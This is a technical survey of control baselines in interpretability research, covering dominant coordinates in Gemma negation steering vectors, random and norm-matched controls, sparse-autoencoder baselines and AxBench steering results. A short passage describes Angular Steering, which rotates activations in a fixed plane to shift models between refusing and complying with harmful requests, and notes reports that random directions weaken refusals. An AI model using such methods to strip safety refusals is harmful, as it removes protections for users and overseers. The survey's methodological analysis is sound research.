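For Gemma-3-4B, a total of 0.960 and a remainder of 0.643 imply that $p$ is 0.888, within the reported range of 0.855 to 0.926. For Gemma-3-12B, the same calculation gives 0.893, within the range of 0.839 to 0.932. With a share of 0.89, two vectors would have a cosine of 0.89 even if their other coordinates were orthogonal, and 0.78 if those coordinates were exact opposites.

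Gemma-3-1B shows the reverse effect because the shares differ between languages. If one vector has a share $p$ and the other a share $q$, the formula becomes

$$\cos(u, v) = \pm\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\;c$$

with a minus sign if the two values have opposite signs. Take the extremes in that model, 52.7 and 0.2 per cent. The first term is only 0.03, because one vector has almost nothing on the coordinate. The factor in front of $c$ is 0.69, because the other vector has less than half of its squared length left for the rest. With a remainder of 0.642, the cosine comes to 0.47, or 0.41 if the signs differ. If one language had the large share and the other three had 0.2 per cent, the average over all six pairs would be between 0.53 and 0.56, close to the reported 0.540.

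Without the large coordinate, the averages for all six models lie between 0.64 and 0.68, so the Gemma vectors are no more alike across languages than those of Qwen or Llama. These values are still far from chance, since two random vectors with a few thousand coordinates typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. It is less clear how much of the similarity is specific to negation. For example, in most of the pairs the negated verb comes at least one token later than its counterpart, and all the languages would share this shift. Comparing the vectors with ones for another grammatical contrast would help separate such shared features from negation itself.

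### Where the observation comes from

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) discovered in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few coordinates can dominate cosine similarity. They studied the activations of individual words in four older models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Earlier research had found that any two random words look very similar in such models. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (|u||v|)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.981, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6 per cent of it.

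To test whether the model relies on the same coordinates, they also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence. The coordinates that dominated the cosine similarity did not dominate the model's behaviour. High similarity in these models could therefore be very weak evidence about what they compute.

A large but constant coordinate raises the cosine between activations, but it cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one average activation from another to get a steering vector. The coordinate in the Gemma vectors must therefore differ between negated and affirmative sentences. Nguyen and colleagues do not settle why. Sampling error could explain the difference, though it would have to give similar shares and the same sign in all four languages. The later position of the negated verb could also explain it, since Timkey and van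 Schijndel found that their dominant coordinates correlated strongly with position and punctuation.

They recommend standardising the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that this can help detect a concept. They classified answers to questions as correct or incorrect by whether an activation lay closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. In GPT-2, standardising raised this method's score from 0.47 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.2-3B, it made almost no difference (0.904 against 0.910). They attribute the failure on raw activations to a few coordinates with very large values, which can dominate the distance to either average.

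### Removing the coordinate

To test whether the large coordinate also caused the flips, Nguyen and colleagues set it to zero in each Gemma vector, rescaled the vector to its original length and repeated the experiments within and between languages. Flip rates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the 1B model, 0.4 in the 4B and 0.5 in the 12B. The largest changes were 3, 2 and 4 points, respectively.

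The vectors can therefore flip polarity without this coordinate. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that it has no causal importance for polarity, but their test both removed the coordinate and enlarged all the others. Removing a share $p$ of the squared length leaves $\sqrt{1-p}$ of the original length, so restoring the length multiplies every other coordinate by $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. In Gemma-3-4B, this factor is between 2.6 and 3.7, depending on the language.

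Rescaling is useful because it keeps the shrinkage from normalization the same, but separating the coordinate from the rest of the vector would take four interventions. The table shows how much each of these, and the random vector discussed below, would push the activation when the share is 0.89.

| Added vector | Push on the large coordinate | Combined push on the others | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
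| Original vector | 0.94 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Coordinate set to zero, then rescaled | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Coordinate set to zero, not rescaled | 0 | 0.33 | No |
| Large coordinate alone | 0.94 | 0 | No |
| Random direction of the same length | about 0.02 | 1.00 | Yes |

If the coordinate does nothing, the first and third rows should give equal flip rates and the fourth should give no flips. The reported result then also implies that tripling the strength of the other coordinates hardly matters, which is possible. In layer 10 of Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate for adding negations in English stayed at 95 per cent when the strength rose from 2 to 6. But in layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, the rate was 9 per cent at a strength of 2, 97 per cent at 4 and 67 per cent at 6. The vector in the main experiment came from layer 10 of Gemma-3-4B, where the range of strengths that work may be wider.

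The coordinate is probably inert, or nearly so. If it did contribute to the flips, strengthening the other coordinates must have made up for its loss, which would be a considerable coincidence across three models and many combinations of languages. Flip rates barely moved even in Gemma-3-1B, where rescaling multiplied the other coordinates by at most 1.45. However, many of the rates were too close to 100 per cent to reveal a small contribution.

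### Why the random directions were a strict control

As a control, Nguyen and colleagues also drew five random vectors, scaled them to the length of the negation vector and added them at the same layer with the same strength. The median rate of added negations was 0 per cent in every model and language. The median rate of removed negations was highest, at 8 per cent, for Chinese in Gemma-3-1B, where the negation vector's rate was 95.5 per cent.

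Random directions were probably a strict control in the two larger Gemma models, though they are often a lenient one. A random vector spreads its length evenly, so almost all of it lies outside the large coordinate. The learned vector for Gemma-3-4B has only 27 to 38 per cent of its length outside that coordinate. If the large coordinate is inert, the random vectors pushed the coordinates that matter 2.6 to 3.7 times as hard as the learned vector did. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the push, so the random vectors would have caused 7 to 14 times the disturbance if both pushes were equally effective for their size, yet they added no negations.

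The removal rates partly fit this account. Random vectors removed negations in up to 8 per cent of cases in the Gemma models but in no more than 1 per cent in Qwen and Llama, where no coordinate dominates. However, the rate was highest in Gemma-3-1B, where the large coordinate's share is smaller, so other differences between the models must also affect the rates.

If a random control vector is strong enough to garble the translation, the output fails the checks on language or content and counts as no flip. The reported rates do not distinguish these garbled translations from good ones that kept their polarity. The results from Qwen and Llama help address this problem, because the control had no extra strength in those models and still produced almost no flips.

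The random vectors also could not have tested the effect of the large coordinate, because their values on it are close to zero. If any vector with a large value on that coordinate would flip polarity, the random vectors would still score zero and the learned vector would still seem to pass. Only the test with the coordinate removed is evidence against this possibility. A useful control would keep the learned vector's value on the large coordinate and randomise the rest.

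A random disturbance can easily make a model drop a word, such as a negation, but it rarely makes the model insert a particular word in the right place. A control is therefore more important when the effect is the loss of a behaviour than when it is a gain. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random directions can also weaken refusals, so a drop in refusals alone does not show that a steering vector represents a particular concept.

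### Norm-matched controls in other studies

Learned and random directions show a similarly large gap in their effect on output language. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran a principal component analysis on activations from parallel English and Chinese sentences and selected the component that best separated the two languages. Adding this direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters in answers to English prompts to 99.4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random vector of equal length. Steering the opposite way cut the share from 89.0 to 0.1 per cent, while the random vector left it at 86.6 per cent.

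These figures rule out a generic effect of length, but a model can score highly even when it no longer works. When Srivastav steered strongly towards Chinese on 200 science questions, every response contained Chinese and none gave a valid final answer. At moderate strength, 98 per cent of responses contained Chinese reasoning and accuracy was 80.5 per cent, down from 92.0 per cent without steering. Nguyen and colleagues' requirement that a translation keep its content guards against counting broken responses as successes.

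Controls matter more when the learned effect is small. Cho and colleagues looked for a direction that represents whether an answer is correct. They derived it from 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 617. At the strongest settings, the vector they added to the model's activations was a quarter as long as an average activation. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 61 per cent when they pushed away from correctness and 52 per cent when they pushed towards it, a difference of 9.1 points before rounding.

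They compared this with a random direction and with the part of a random direction that is perpendicular to the learned one. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the two ends of the scale.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
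| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

Cho and colleagues define specificity as the first column minus the last, and it is at least 4 points in every model. For Gemma-2-2B it is 7.3 points, but most of that comes from the negative control. The sign of a random direction's effect is arbitrary, because the opposite vector was equally likely to be drawn and would have given roughly +4.5. In that model, the random vector changed the error rate more than the learned one did. The evidence is much better for the two Qwen models, where the learned effect is at least nine times as large as either control's.

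The two controls are also nearly the same experiment if they come from the same random draw, as the description suggests. The random vector is already almost perpendicular to the learned one, so removing the small parallel part hardly changes it. The controls' results still differ by up to 1.4 points, which roughly indicates how much these error rates vary without a meaningful change to the vector. The scoring adds to the uncertainty because it judged each answer by whether it shared more words with the correct or the incorrect reference answers.

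### Random planes

Some methods rotate the activation instead of adding a vector. In *Angular Steering* (2025), Vu and Nguyen changed how often models refuse harmful requests by turning their activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane is the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. The other captures how that difference varies between layers. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane and $h_P$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies in it, rotating to the angle $\theta$ gives

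$$h \leftarrow h - h_P + |h_P|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

The activation's length stays the same. As the angle went through a full circle, the models moved from refusing to complying and back, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. When Vu and Nguyen used a random plane instead, refusals changed little or not at all in five of six models.

This control uses the same procedure but probably makes a smaller change. A rotation moves the activation by at most $2|h_P|$. A random plane in $d$ dimensions contains on average $2/d$ of the activation's squared length. In Qwen2.5-7B, where $d$ is 3,584, $|h_P|$ would be about 2.4 per cent of the activation's length, so one rotation could move the activation by at most about 5 per cent of its length. A plane built from the refusal direction probably contains more of the activation, so a rotation in that plane could move it further.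 The result shows that rotating activations does not by itself disrupt refusals, but it does not show what a random change of equal size would do. Small changes might also add up, because the method rotates the activation before every attention and feed-forward block.

### Matching something other than length

Raj compared steering vectors for seven behaviours with three kinds of control: norm-matched random directions, vectors computed after shuffling the labels, and directions scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The learned vectors clearly outperformed all three in four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

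In a model like Gemma-3-4B, these controls would differ greatly in strictness. Shuffling the labels leaves mostly sampling error, which tends to be greatest where activations vary most. If they vary most along an inert coordinate, most of a shuffled vector's length would lie along that coordinate and have no effect. Scaling the shuffled vector to the learned vector's length would then make it too easy to beat. A random direction would be too hard to beat, because almost none of its length would lie along the inert coordinate. Matching the KL divergence avoids both problems, since an inert coordinate adds nothing to the divergence. The next section covers another alternative, covariance-matched baselines.

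*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) matched a random direction to learned ones on the changed activation's length and its angle to the original. In a Gemma model, a combination of three learned directions made the activation 1.243 times as long, with a cosine of 0.786 to the original. The random control gave 1.244 and 0.810. When the added vector is at right angles to the activation, the cosine equals 1 divided by the length ratio (here 0.804). A learned vector can depart from this value by pointing partly along the activation or against it. With this closer match, random directions still rarely produced degenerate text.

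### Angle against length

Aparin and Gaintseva studied the direction and length of activations separately. They found that concepts lie mainly in an activation's direction, which suggests that steering should aim for a particular angle. They defined the concept score $\gamma$ as the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector, and compared methods that reach the same score but produce activations of different lengths.

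Suppose an activation of length $r$ starts with a concept score of $\gamma_0$. Adding a multiple of the steering vector leaves the perpendicular part, $r\sqrt{1-\gamma_0^2}$, unchanged. When the score reaches $\gamma$, that part must make up a fraction $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ of the new length $r'$, so

$$r' = r\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma_0^2}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

Adding the vector to an activation with a score of zero lengthens the activation by 5 per cent to reach a score of 0.3, by 15 per cent to reach 0.5 and by 40 per cent to reach 0.7. A spherical method rotates the activation to the same final direction but restores its original length. In experiments with seven models, the spherical method led to much higher perplexity than addition at high scores, and to larger losses on a general-knowledge test. Since the final directions match, the difference comes from length.

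Keeping the original length therefore affects the results, but length does not fully explain them. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same fixed vector to every token, restoring the original length made little difference. A third method, which rotated each activation by a fixed angle and also preserved its length, produced much higher perplexity at large strengths. The two length-preserving methods differed in how far they rotated each token's activation.

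Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. However, multiplying an activation by 1.2 enlarges the concept and everything else in the same proportion, and the next layer's normalization removes the factor before the layer processes the activation. The extra length matters only when later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, because those outputs are then smaller relative to the activation. This could protect the original content from layers responding to an unusual input, although Aparin and Gaintseva tested neither explanation.

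The large coordinate is also a problem when steering angles are matched. Suppose a vector like Gemma-3-4B's moves an activation from a concept score of 0 to 0.7. The addition has to be about 0.98 times as long as the activation, but only 0.32 of that falls outside the large coordinate. If the vector had no dominant coordinate, nearly all of the 0.98 would fall outside that coordinate. If the large coordinate is inert, two models steered to the same angle could therefore differ threefold in how strongly the intervention pushes the features that affect the output.

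## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

Comparing a steering vector with plain random directions often makes it look better than it is, but early comparisons of this kind underrated sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers then compared SAEs with covariance-matched baselines, and later with controls that randomise the language model or parts of the SAE.

### How an SAE becomes an intervention

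An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, whose entries researchers call latents. Its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximate copy of $x$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The function $f$ sets most latents to zero, and $d_j$ is the decoder direction that belongs to latent $j$. Researchers record activations while a model reads a large amount of text, and train the SAE to minimise the average of

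$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises active latents. Some newer designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest latents. Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one concept, such as baseball, and that $d_j$ will be the direction in which the model represents it. Both hopes need separate evidence, because the objective has no term for concepts or for the model's output.

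A trained SAE can serve as an intervention in two ways. The experimenter can replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. To steer the model, the experimenter can instead set one latent to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode the result, and add back the original error $x - \hat{x}$. Everything except the edited latent then cancels out, which leaves

$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - z_j)\, d_j$$

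This is ordinary steering along $d_j$, with a strength that depends on how active the latent already was.

### Reconstruction errors and the choice of baseline

If an SAE captures the information a model uses, replacing $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ should hardly change the model's predictions. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by comparing each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from $x$. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, measured by KL divergence, so the SAEs seemed to be losing information that the model needed.

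Seven months later, Lee and Heimersheim showed that most of this gap came from the choice of baseline. Gurnee's random points were isotropic (they had no preferred direction), unlike real activations. Lee and Heimersheim compared five ways of choosing the direction of a push. In the table, $c$ is an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and $r$ is a real activation from another piece of text.

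| Baseline | Direction of the push | Subtracts the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random vector | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | $c - x$ | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $c_1 - c_2$ | No |
| Real difference | $r - x$ | Yes |
| Real mixture | $r_1 - r_2$ | No |

Earlier work by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had used the two difference baselines, which push the activation towards some target $t$. Moving a distance $a$ from $x$ towards $t$ gives

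$$x + a\,\frac{t - x}{|t - x|} = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\, t, \qquad \beta = \frac{a}{|t-x|}$$

The push therefore adds some of the target and removes a fraction $\beta$ of the original activation. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are about 82 apart on average, so a push of length 20 removes roughly a quarter of the original. The mixture baselines add the same kind of content without removing any of the original.

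The removal matters because models seem more sensitive to losing content than to gaining it. Lee and Heimersheim cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which deleting an SAE feature changed the output far more than doubling it. In their own tests, both difference baselines had larger effects than the corresponding mixtures. An SAE's error does not necessarily remove the original activation, so comparing it with a difference baseline would make the error's effect look smaller than it is.

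Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards real activations affected GPT-2 more than pushes towards covariance-matched ones, which suggested that real activations contain important structure beyond their covariance. The two mixture baselines, which avoid the subtraction, differed very little, so the earlier gap probably came from the subtraction rather than from such structure.

Compared with either mixture, SAE reconstructions no longer looked unusually harmful. In layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched mixture, across SAEs with different numbers of active latents. The match was looser in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain the differences. Matching this baseline is a modest achievement, since it means only that an SAE's error does about as much damage as a random combination, of the same length, of the model's ordinary features.

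The isotropic baseline had also made SAEs' decoder directions look better than they were. Earlier tests had found that pushing along these directions changed the output more than pushing in random directions, which suggested that SAEs find the directions a model uses. Lee and Heimersheim found the same when the random directions were isotropic. Compared with the covariance-matched mixture, however, some SAEs' directions had a larger effect and others a smaller one. The directions had more effect in SAEs with fewer active latents. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output did no better on this test than those trained only to reconstruct activations.

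### What the errors contain

Later work explains why isotropic noise was a poor model of SAE errors. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vectors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

A linear map $B$ from the activations to the SAE errors explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the errors, depending on the SAE. If the activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the predictable part of the error has covariance $B\Sigma B^\top$, so it tends to be spread unevenly across directions, as the activations are. A covariance-matched baseline is also spread unevenly, unlike isotropic noise.

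The rest of the error, the unpredictable part, may be harder to eliminate. In the middle layers they studied most closely, Engels and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, when the number of active latents was fixed. A second SAE trained on this part reconstructed it less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both parts increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Gurnee was therefore right to suspect that SAE errors are systematic, although their effect on the output is not unusually large for systematic errors.

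In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model treats combinations of SAE latents like real activations. They gradually moved activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small towards various targets and recorded the distance at which the final-layer activation changed most steeply. That distance was about 21 for real targets and 26 for covariance-matched random ones. It was 25 for targets built from random latents that fire about as often as the original ones, and 22 when those latents also had realistic angles to one another.

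A random collection of latents is therefore a poor imitation of a real activation. Some of the improvement from realistic angles came from those targets being closer to the starting point, and the gap narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues adjusted for distance. All their pushes also subtract the original activation, as in the difference baselines, so part of the gap between real and random targets may have the same cause as in Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment. But a separate test supports Giglemiani and colleagues' conclusion. Small random pushes hardly affected the output when they started from real activations, but changed it more when they started from artificial ones, even those with realistic angles.

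### SAEs trained on random transformers

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether a language model can describe its latents. In this procedure, called automated interpretability, one model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on randomised networks. Randomising the network had already become a standard control for attribution maps.

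They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in three ways. In the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. The third was the model before its first training step. As a negative control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

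In the largest model, scores for the trained network and its randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest models, however, the trained network still scored clearly higher on interpretability. Heap and colleagues note that earlier research also found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, and that SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

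The negative control suggests where the high scores come from. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent input vector, and traces of this vector survive in the residual stream. A latent that fires on "baseball" is easy to describe, even if the network has never learned anything about sport. The arithmetic is simple in the case of a single layer without non-linear steps. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Ds$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

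$$Wx = (WD)\,s$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse coefficients have not, so an SAE can still be used to look for $s$. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make their inputs easier to describe sparsely, including inputs with no sparse structure. They did not determine which effect matters more in full transformers.

They then looked for a measure that would reveal the difference. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy

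$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 bits if the latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy is not enough to show abstraction, though, because the negative control, whose latents meant nothing, also had consistently high entropy.

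An SAE whose features respond to single words in a random network may be describing that network correctly, but its high interpretability score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues reach the same conclusion and do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, and compared them with three versions whose training they restricted:

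- The Frozen Decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Training can still adjust the encoder, which determines when each latent fires and how strongly.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, but training can move each one as long as its cosine with its starting position stays at or above 0.8. The encoder trains freely.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training can adjust the thresholds for firing and all the decoder directions.

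Explained variance, one of four tests of the SAEs, measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, with 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. Automated interpretability measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicts whether a passage activates a latent. Sparse probing selects the single latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on that latent. Chance is 0.5 for both automated interpretability and sparse probing.

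Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For a statement about Paris, the experimenter copies in some latents from the token "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of the model's success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines, 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). The baseline figures are for the best baseline on each test. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens, with an average of 160 active latents.

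| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure. The Frozen Decoder does well on probing but poorly on causal editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. The Frozen Decoder in this table also contains some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations. With isotropic directions, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, while the probing score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

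The trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. These comparisons covered every frozen version across three layers in two language models, with three training runs for each. It is therefore too strong to say that the frozen SAEs "match" the trained ones, but the gaps are small given how severely the frozen SAEs are restricted.

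### What the frozen SAEs still learn

The interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The headline figure of 0.87 comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose encoder was trained without restriction. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Automated interpretability can therefore distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, but it gives almost no information about whether the decoder directions are right.

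The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less frozen than it appears. Write a decoder direction as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $d_0$ is its random starting point and $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$ freely. If $u$ points along a real feature of the model, $d$ has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. By chance, even the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09. A cosine of 0.6 is a great deal of learning by comparison.

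Korznikov and colleagues argue otherwise, calculating that a given feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any decoder direction. That calculation rules out a cosine near 1 with an arbitrary feature, but not partial alignment, so their stricter versions are better evidence. When the cosine had to be at least 0.95, the free part of each direction had a length of only 0.31. The causal editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, still not far below the trained SAE's 0.72 on both.

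Sparse probing gives high scores partly because it selects the best of many latents. As a rough illustration, suppose that activations vary equally in all directions, and that the distance between the averages for two classes of text is 0.2 times the typical distance between an activation and its own class average. A typical random direction then separates the classes by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough for 54 per cent accuracy. The best of 73,728 random directions separates them by about 0.86, enough for 67 per cent. Such a search could produce a score like the Frozen Encoder's 64 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues likewise attribute part of the probing scores to the size of the dictionary.

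Causal editing also involves a search. For each kind of fact, the experimenter trains a mask that selects which latents to copy. Even if no single decoder direction represents a country, a combination of many may come close. The same freedom let distributed alignment search find artificial links in CausalGym, though here the search can only switch latents on or off.

In the other two settings, the test could barely distinguish trained SAEs from the baselines. An edit that does nothing fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others, so it scores about 0.5. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 in Llama-3-8B. One frozen SAE in Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 for causal editing. When the trained SAE can barely perform the edit, a similar baseline score is no evidence that random directions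 work just as well.

### Whether the SAEs or the metrics are at fault

The frozen baselines are mainly evidence against the metrics, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results in the same way. If a largely random SAE can score nearly as well on probing or causal editing as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence of learned features. The trained SAE may still have found real features, and the baseline may have reached its score by other means. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen versions alongside every new SAE design and comparing their scores with the trained SAE's separately for each test.

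Another experiment in the same paper is evidence against the SAEs themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent.

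When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four still explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. Because the true directions were known, a poor metric cannot explain this failure. However, the data were simpler than real activations, with features that occurred independently. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK SAEs again came close to the trained one.

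Another way to test a dictionary is to train it twice from different random starting points and compare the results. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited computing power, reconstruction can seem to plateau while the similarity between two trained decoders is still within 1.5 per cent of the level for random dictionaries. This supports the warning about explained variance, but longer training might produce more consistent directions.

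There appears to be no published rebuttal of Korznikov and colleagues. The strongest recent defence of SAEs concerns a different test, in which a single latent must steer the model's writing.

### Steering with single latents

AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, found that SAEs steer worse than simple baselines. A model answers ordinary instructions under an intervention meant to introduce a concept. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Asking the model to mention the concept worked much better than using an SAE.

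Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that incorrect labels caused SAEs' poor steering results on AxBench. The benchmark took its descriptions of latents from a public database, and language models had written them. If a latent is labeled "baseball" but actually represents stadiums, using it to steer toward baseball will fail even if the SAE has found a good feature.

They took labels from Stack Exchange instead, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

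In Gemma-2-9B, latents chosen in this way steered far better than AxBench had reported. With tags from several forums, they scored about as well as AxBench's low-rank adapter (LoRA), but still below prompting. In one example, the model was steered with a latent labelled "alcohol" and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The response scored 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other criteria, for an overall score of 1.5. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that fired on a topic usually also promoted it.

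The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used other concepts. Their tags may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. They point out that easier tags alone would not explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the rating for including the concept. Selection also helped, since the latents their method picked steered better than random ones even with the old descriptions. The same approach failed with SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

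Christopher Potts, one of the creators of AxBench, responded in June 2026 with a song that mocked both SAEs and rival methods. The notes to its lyrics, *Methodological disaster zone*, argue that SAE research often uses labelled data even though supporters advertise the method as unsupervised. A more basic problem, according to the notes, is that even a perfect reconstruction with a fixed number of active latents does not determine a unique set of features, so two different dictionaries could describe the same activations equally well.

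Good steering is still more specific evidence than a good score for probing or causal editing. Probing does not use the decoder directions, and causal editing can combine many of them. Steering with one latent adds only its decoder direction, $d_j$, so that direction must itself promote the concept. A Frozen Decoder should therefore do badly on this test, as random directions did when Nguyen and colleagues tried to add negations. Jørgensen and Hansen did not include a frozen SAE. Running their labelling and selection method on one would show how much of the steering depends on learned directions and how much a search through 131,000 random directions could achieve.

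## Steering vectors tested on tasks they were not built for

A steering vector can beat every random baseline even if it only promotes one word. A cross-target control can detect this by applying the vector to a task where that word is the wrong answer.

### A repair applied only to failing items

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, ran this control on a vector that seemed to repair a gap in a model's reasoning. Each item in their benchmark has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise and "contradiction" if it conflicts with it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, answered "entailment" almost every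 time, so it got over 99 per cent of the entailment items right and none of the 4,957 contradiction items.

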